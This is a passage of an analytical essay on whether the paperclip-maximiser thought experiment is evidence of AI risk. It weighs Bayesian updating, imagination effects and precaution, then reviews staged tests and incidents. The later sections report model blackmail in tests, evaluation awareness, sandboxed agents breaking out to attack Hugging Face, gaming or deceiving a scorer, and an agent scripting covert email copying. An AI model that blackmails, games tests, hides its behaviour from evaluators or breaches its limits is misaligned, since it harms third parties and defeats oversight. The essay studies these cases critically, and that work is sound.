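If they check the argument and become certain it holds up, they should raise their probability from 0.5 to 0.9, even though they haven't observed an AI. If they are only 80% sure after checking, they should raise it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The check could also have lowered their estimate to 0.1, so before making it they should expect no change on average. Someone who knows in advance that the story will make them more worried should either be more worried already or distrust the story's effect on them. Hearing the argument again with stamps instead of paperclips is no reason to update again, unless the new version makes them notice a step they had missed.

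Einstein's derivation supported the theory he started from because it ended in something astronomers had measured, but the standard response ends in a catastrophe nobody has observed, so it can't support its premises in this way. It shows only that someone who is confident in the premises should be equally confident in the conclusion. Someone who finds the conclusion incredible could instead become less confident in the premises. Garber's answer therefore justifies raising the chance that an indifferent AI with the power to convert the planet would do so, but not the chance that an AI will be indifferent or will get that power.

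John Norton's view of thought experiments leads to a similar result. He regards them as arguments with picturesque details, and thinks they are only as reliable as those arguments. Galileo, for example, imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier stones fell faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. We can therefore see, without an experiment, that the assumption contradicts itself.

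By Norton's standard, the five premises for planet conversion should be just as convincing without the paperclips. If a story is more convincing than its written-out premises, some detail is probably acting as a hidden premise. For example, people usually imagine the paperclip maximiser as the only powerful agent in the world, so they assume without argument that it will have no rivals.

### Dispositions that matter in ordinary situations

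A defender of the hypothetical can admit that no AI is ever likely to get a whole planet and still think the hypothetical is useful. Suppose a man applying for a job at a bank says he would empty the vault if he were certain of getting away with it. The bank will never give him that certainty, but it still has a good reason not to hire him, because cashiers often have chances to steal small amounts at little risk. An AI that would take the whole planet if it were unopposed might also drain a marsh when no regulator was watching.

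The applicant's answer is evidence because he is a real person and could have answered differently, whereas the indifferent agent responds as it does because its author described it that way. The hypothetical can help people decide which small acts to look out for, but it can't show whether any real AI is disposed to commit them. To learn that, researchers have to put a real system in a situation where it could do something similar.

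An agent's behaviour in an extreme situation can also be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary ones, and vice versa. Svarc observes that countries have goals that conflict with those of many people, and that this alone is no reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries keep the peace partly because each fears the damage others could do. People might be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI in this way. If so, peace between countries is weak evidence of how an AI would behave if it had nothing to fear. By the same reasoning, an AI that would convert the planet if it had nothing to fear might cooperate while people could still threaten it.

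### When the agent's goals affect its chance of power

Critics who accept the standard response can still estimate a low risk by assigning a low P(power). But that probability may depend on what the AI wants. An agent that could use a planet's worth of resources has a strong reason to seek power, while one with modest goals may not.

Suppose half of all advanced AIs are indifferent and want as many resources as possible, and that each of these has a 10% chance of gaining unopposed power. The other half have a 1% chance each. An AI picked at random then has a 5.5% chance of gaining power, but about 91% of the AIs that do gain it are indifferent. If 90% of the indifferent AIs with power convert the planet and none of the others do, the risk from a randomly chosen AI is

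0.5 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 4.5%

The formula uses the share of would-be converters among the AIs that gain power, not among all AIs. Someone who overlooked the connection might instead multiply 5.5% by 45%, the share of all AIs that would convert the planet if they could. They would get about 2.5%, little more than half of the correct figure.

The connection could also lower the risk, because people might give more power to AIs that had proved considerate. If considerate AIs had a 10% chance of gaining unopposed power and indifferent ones only 1%, the risk would fall to 0.45%. But people would have to be able to tell the two apart, and an indifferent AI would have a strong reason to appear considerate.

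How people treat AIs may affect both probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AIs might live under hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them with newer models, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or self-preservation would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. Grossi imagines a failed attempt to ban AI research. Methods of controlling AI would have fallen behind in the meantime, and the AI that emerged might learn that people had tried to prevent its existence and see them as a threat. These are reasons for an AI to fight people rather than to destroy forests, but an AI that won would have the unopposed power that planet conversion requires.

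### Precaution does not raise the probability

High stakes can justify a precaution against something improbable. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and buying insurance doesn't mean they think one has become more likely. Similarly, someone might accept the whole critique and still support safeguards because losing the biosphere would be so bad.

Anyone deciding how much to spend on a safeguard would still need a rough probability of planet conversion. Suppose someone puts the chance that an agent gains the power to convert the planet at 2%, and a safeguard would halve the risk of conversion but cost 0.6% of the living planet's value. If there is a 50% chance that the agent would use the power this way, the risk is 1.0%, and the safeguard saves an expected 0.5% of that value, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 90%, the risk is 1.8%, and the safeguard saves an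 expected 0.9% and is worth buying. An argument about what the agent would do with the power can therefore change the right decision, even for someone who thinks the agent is unlikely to get it.

The precautionary principle is supposed to help when probabilities are too uncertain for such calculations. Roughly, decision-makers who follow it avoid policies that have a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. Kate Vredenburgh, in another reply to Cappelen and colleagues, points out that the result depends on whether they judge each decision separately or all of them together. Suppose a government rejects any risk above 1%, and developers ask it to approve 1,000 AI systems, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it considers them one at a time, it will approve them all. Together they carry a risk of

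1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

so if it considered them as a group, it would reject them. The principle itself doesn't settle which way the government should count.

Precautions also have drawbacks and risks. In Scientific American, Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", because people care a great deal about the benefits of AI. He prefers measures such as better pandemic surveillance and limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, which would also reduce other dangers. In a passage Gyges quotes, Bostrom notes that most people alive today will die within a few decades, and that superintelligence might change this. If an imagined catastrophe, however improbable, could justify a precaution, Grossi's story of the failed ban would be just as good a reason not to attempt a ban.

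### How imagining an event affects judgement

Psychologists have found that people tend to consider an event more likely after they have imagined it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments designed to show this. In the first, conducted with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election, students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and the outcome they had imagined then seemed more likely to them.

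The instructions to imagine a Carter victory or a Ford victory contained no news about the campaign, but they pushed the students' expectations in opposite directions. The students' beliefs therefore changed without any good reason, and the critic suspects the same has happened to people who hear about the paperclip maximiser.

Earlier researchers had found that people think an event is more likely after explaining how it might happen, and thought this was because the explanation supplied causes. Carroll proposed instead that explaining the event made it easier to imagine. This proposal applies the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested the heuristic by asking people whether certain letters appear more often as the first or third letter of a word. Many people choose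 the first, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

Many Labs 3, a replication project, repeated the letter task in 2016 with about 2,900 participants. Their answers favoured the first position by half a standard deviation on average. This supports the mechanism behind Carroll's explanation, but it doesn't confirm that imagining a future event makes it seem more likely, because the participants were judging letters.

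The effect might be weaker for planet conversion than for an election. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in an imagined future event if it fits with what they know about their own lives. Vividness and ease of imagination are also associated with stronger belief. People may vividly imagine an Earth covered in factories, but nothing like it has happened in their lives. But imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect, and people who follow debates about AI often hear the example of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips.

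These findings give people a reason to ask why their estimate of the risk changed, but they don't show that people who worry about planet conversion are overestimating it. If people overrate what they can easily picture, they may also underrate dangers they have never pictured, so someone who had never thought about an indifferent AI might have started with an estimate that was too low.

### When a hypothetical should change a belief

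One way to test whether the hypothetical is evidence of risk is to estimate, before and after hearing it, the probability that the agent gains power and, separately, the probability that it converts the planet if it does, and then to justify any change. Noticing a missed implication is a good reason to change an estimate, as is learning that an assumed requirement isn't necessary, but picturing the scene more clearly isn't.

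A forester might think that only a hostile AI would destroy a forest. If she learns from the standard response that an AI might clear the forest for solar panels without hostility, she should raise her estimate of the chance of conversion given power. She should not raise P(power), because the AI's power is an assumption of the story. Her colleague already knows that hostility isn't necessary, but he expects AIs trained on human writing to care about forests. He has no reason to change either estimate until he gets evidence about what such training produces.

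The forester can also change the story and see whether her reaction changes. She could replace the paperclips with something dull, such as tax records, or imagine in equal detail an AI that leaves for the asteroids and never comes back. If the dull version no longer worries her, or the asteroid story reassures her as easily as the original alarmed her, she was probably reacting to the imagery. If she is still worried, she can go back to the five premises and ask how likely each one is.

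## What staged tests and real incidents add

One way to find out what training on human writing produces is to run a staged test, in which experimenters put a trained system in an invented situation and record what it does. This replaces a hypothetical question with an observation, but the result may depend on choices the experimenters made when they built the situation.

### Invented scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025; excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026), the AI developer Anthropic tested whether models acting as agents for a company would turn against it when something blocked their goals. Models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm, through blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. In the blackmail scenario, a model could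 use a threat to prevent an imminent event. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned strategically and were not simply confused. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

The study bears on premise 4 because it suggests that any reluctance to harm people a model has learned may not stop it when harm would serve its goal. But "some willingness" could describe a model that blackmails someone in nearly every run or in one run in a thousand. The rate also depends on the scenario. A model with two ways to act, one of them blackmail, will probably choose blackmail more often than one with twenty.

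In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They recommend that AI researchers avoid the same mistakes. In one well-known anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or named the water and then the bird.

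A model's written reasons for blackmail are similarly ambiguous. The model may be carrying out a plan, or it may be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event. Experimenters could test which explanation is right by changing the scenario so that blackmail no longer helped the model achieve its goal. If it blackmailed people just as often, the goal could hardly be the reason.

The distinction matters for predicting what an AI would do with a planet, because nobody can observe that case and any prediction has to rest on an explanation of the cases people have observed. It matters less to the person being blackmailed, or to a company deciding whether to let a model handle its email.

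Newer models still overstep in tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a human into running malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues work, ran the tests.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a summary of a post by OpenAI, explains that this can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is in real use. Newer and more capable models show more evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

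Suppose a model recognises a share *m* of its tests. If it causes harm at a rate *t* when it believes it is in a test and at a rate *r* when it believes the situation is real, the experimenters will measure

m × t + (1 − m) × r

Suppose *m* is 80%. A model that behaves well for the experimenters might have a *t* of 1% and an *r* of 10%. They would measure a harm rate of 2.8%, although the model would cause harm in 10% of real situations. A model that treats tests as a game might instead have a *t* of 10% and an *r* of 1%. The experimenters would then measure 8.2%, when the rate in real situations was 1%.

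OpenAI seems to have found an example of the second kind of error when it compared real work with similar test cases. Models that scored high on "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how somebody will judge them, followed warnings more often in real work than in the tests, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic ran 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations in which its model Claude should have had no internet access. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that an error gave Claude access in a handful of them, and that it attacked real organisations it mistook for part of the exercise. This is a reason to worry about capable systems, but it is weak evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a bystander.

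### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious known case began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden code from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved that way. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from each other and from the public internet.

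Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt made the estimates of deaths after an AI takeover discussed earlier.

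OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

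Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), explained the attack as a search for the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would score them. The table shows the reasons the researchers identified for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
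|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons and didn't have time to check the results closely. The classifying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

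The agents had a way to work out the hidden codes. They held back because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got a code the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting their codes. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the imagined check by deception.

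### Doubt about a modest goal

Passing a test, like making a million paperclips, is a goal that an agent can complete. The agent in the paperclip example kept using more resources because it could never be certain that it had succeeded, and the ExploitGym agents escalated for much the same reason. They also collected resources with many possible uses, such as login details and access to other machines, often without a clear idea of how they would help. Mowshowitz had already called similar behaviour by OpenAI's models an early form of instrumental convergence. The breach is better evidence for instrumental convergence than any invented scenario, because nobody had designed the situation to produce this behaviour.

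Other observations count against the idea that the agents would pursue every possible gain. One agent planned a risky experiment to learn more about the scorer, then dropped it. The agent was already more than 90% sure of what it needed to know, and it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a 20% risk of failing its own task. The agent that had coordinated much of the work apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when its searches found no link to the test programs. Many agents, including the leaders of the attack, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, so it is unknown how far the others would have gone.

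Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), argues that the agent did what OpenAI had asked, cheating to do it, and so had not gone rogue. He is right that the agents didn't need a motive of their own. But their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI's summary of the incident describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks. The standard response describes the same kind of agent on a much larger scale, one that has no malice but knowingly ignores limits to reach a narrow goal.

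### Were the agents indifferent?

Concern for others stopped the agents only occasionally. One refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and held back for ethical reasons, but it continued the intrusion. When an agent asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the message as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

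In the threshold model, these agents seem to have given other people's interests a small weight that the task usually outweighed. They may instead have learned to write cautious sentences that had little effect on what they did. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

Many agents also helped each other, and some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. Wijk and colleagues call this altruism. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about human traits applies here, because OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, and they may just have been following that training.

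None of these choices involved any living thing other than people. An AI that would protect forests and one that would clear them might have been equally likely to break into a dataset company to pass a test. If so, the breach isn't evidence of which kind OpenAI had built.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part, but this is less evidence than their number suggests. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and they had read the same messages, so their decisions are closer to one observation of one model than to hundreds of separate ones. Treating the decisions as independent would overstate the evidence. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2, ten of them would multiply the odds on a hypothesis by 1,024.

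### How common the incidents are

Meta and Google have also acknowledged that models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. They and Anthropic blamed test environments that had been left connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had worked around their restrictions. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected. It disclosed six more incidents in September, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

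The state of California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested the claim, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI told ITPro in September that it had found nothing else as severe or large as the Hugging Face breach.

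Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. If that is right, the behaviour was a training accident and had little to do with an agent pursuing a goal. Counting every incident as the same kind of event would overstate the support for instrumental convergence.

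A count also depends on how thoroughly people look for incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic missed a fourth incident because it had used an AI to search its transcripts. A low rate may also reflect a lack of opportunity. If an error gives internet access to 10 of 100,000 test runs and the agent attacks a real company in five of those, only one run in 20,000 ends in an attack, yet the agent attacks half the time when it can. The overall incident rate can't separate how often an agent has the opportunity from how often it then attacks, which is the distinction between P(power) and the chance of conversion given power.

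### From 41 workers to a planet

Even if each of the 41 workers at Hugging Face had its own machine drawing a kilowatt, the agents would have been using only about 41 kilowatts. The Earth absorbs about three trillion times as much power from sunlight. Any extrapolation from the first figure to the second depends on assumptions about the agent's goal.

The saturating and linear utility functions used earlier show why. Agents with either one start out almost identical. When each has used 1% of *k*, the satiable agent still values a small additional amount at 99% of what the linear agent does. The gap grows large only once they have used about *k* or more, so an observer who saw both break into a server could not tell them apart. Small oversteps by agents that haven't yet finished their tasks are therefore consistent with almost any view of what they would do with a planet.

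More oversteps don't have to mean larger ones. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. If every action carried a one-in-10,000 chance of crossing some line, the chance of at least one crossing in that many actions would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

Longer runs would make at least one overstep almost certain, even if the agent's goals stayed the same and no single overstep got worse. OpenAI met a version of this problem in a model it had trained for long tasks and was using internally. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and that tests before deployment had missed new kinds of failure.

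Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved like the agents in the July breach could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast is mainly about capability, and it is a reason to raise estimates of how much control AIs might gain over computers. A botnet would still depend on people for electricity and spare parts, and the July breach did not test whether the agents could manage without that help.

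Since the breach, people have been quick to suspect AI of causing other events. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority in November, the US homeland security secretary said an acquaintance suspected superintelligence. Investigators and the companies traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

### Observations that would narrow the gap

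A useful experiment would be to tell some ExploitGym agents that they had passed and that the result was final, leave extra resources within reach, and see whether they kept collecting login details. If an agent stopped, that would suggest it was satiable, at least for that goal. Continuing would be stronger evidence for premise 2 than anything the July agents did, because their tasks were unfinished.

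Researchers could also measure how much of its goal an agent gives up to avoid harming others. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, but the agent could finish sooner by destroying a stranger's files. Researchers could vary the time saved until the agent's choice changed. If it reliably refused to destroy the files to save one minute, it would be giving up about 1% of its result. That is ten million times the billionth that an agent in space might lose by sparing the Earth. An agent that destroyed the files to save a minute could still care enough to give up a billionth, so refusal would be stronger evidence of safety than acceptance would be of danger. Refusal would be reassuring only if the agent's care stayed a fixed share of what it valued as its opportunities grew, and if it cared about nature as well as people's files.

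An experiment on how an agent treats nature would need to include some nature that the agent could damage. For example, the agent could plan a power network in a realistic simulation where the cheapest route crossed a marsh that nobody had told it to protect. Training on human writing might lead it to go round the marsh, or at least to mention it. The result would give the forester's colleague the evidence he or she lacks, though researchers would have to disguise the purpose well enough that the agent didn't just give the answer it predicted they wanted.

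Researchers also need to know why agents overstepped in the cases already seen. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation at OpenAI left out both questions. If agents cheated because training on impossible tasks had rewarded cheating, developers could change the tasks, and the breach would be weak evidence about agents trained differently. Extrapolating from the behaviour would be more reasonable if it also appeared after very different kinds of training.

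OpenAI built new tests from the failures of its long-running model and found that improving its models' performance on those tests also made the models safer in real use. Results can therefore carry over when a test closely resembles the real situation. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers.

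Evidence about power would have to come from different experiments. Engineers can measure, for example, how long an automated mine or power station runs before a human has to repair it. If that time stayed at a few days while agents became much better at breaking into computers, the July breach would be a poor guide to the chance of planet conversion. If it rose to several years, one of the main practical obstacles would be disappearing, whatever the agents wanted.
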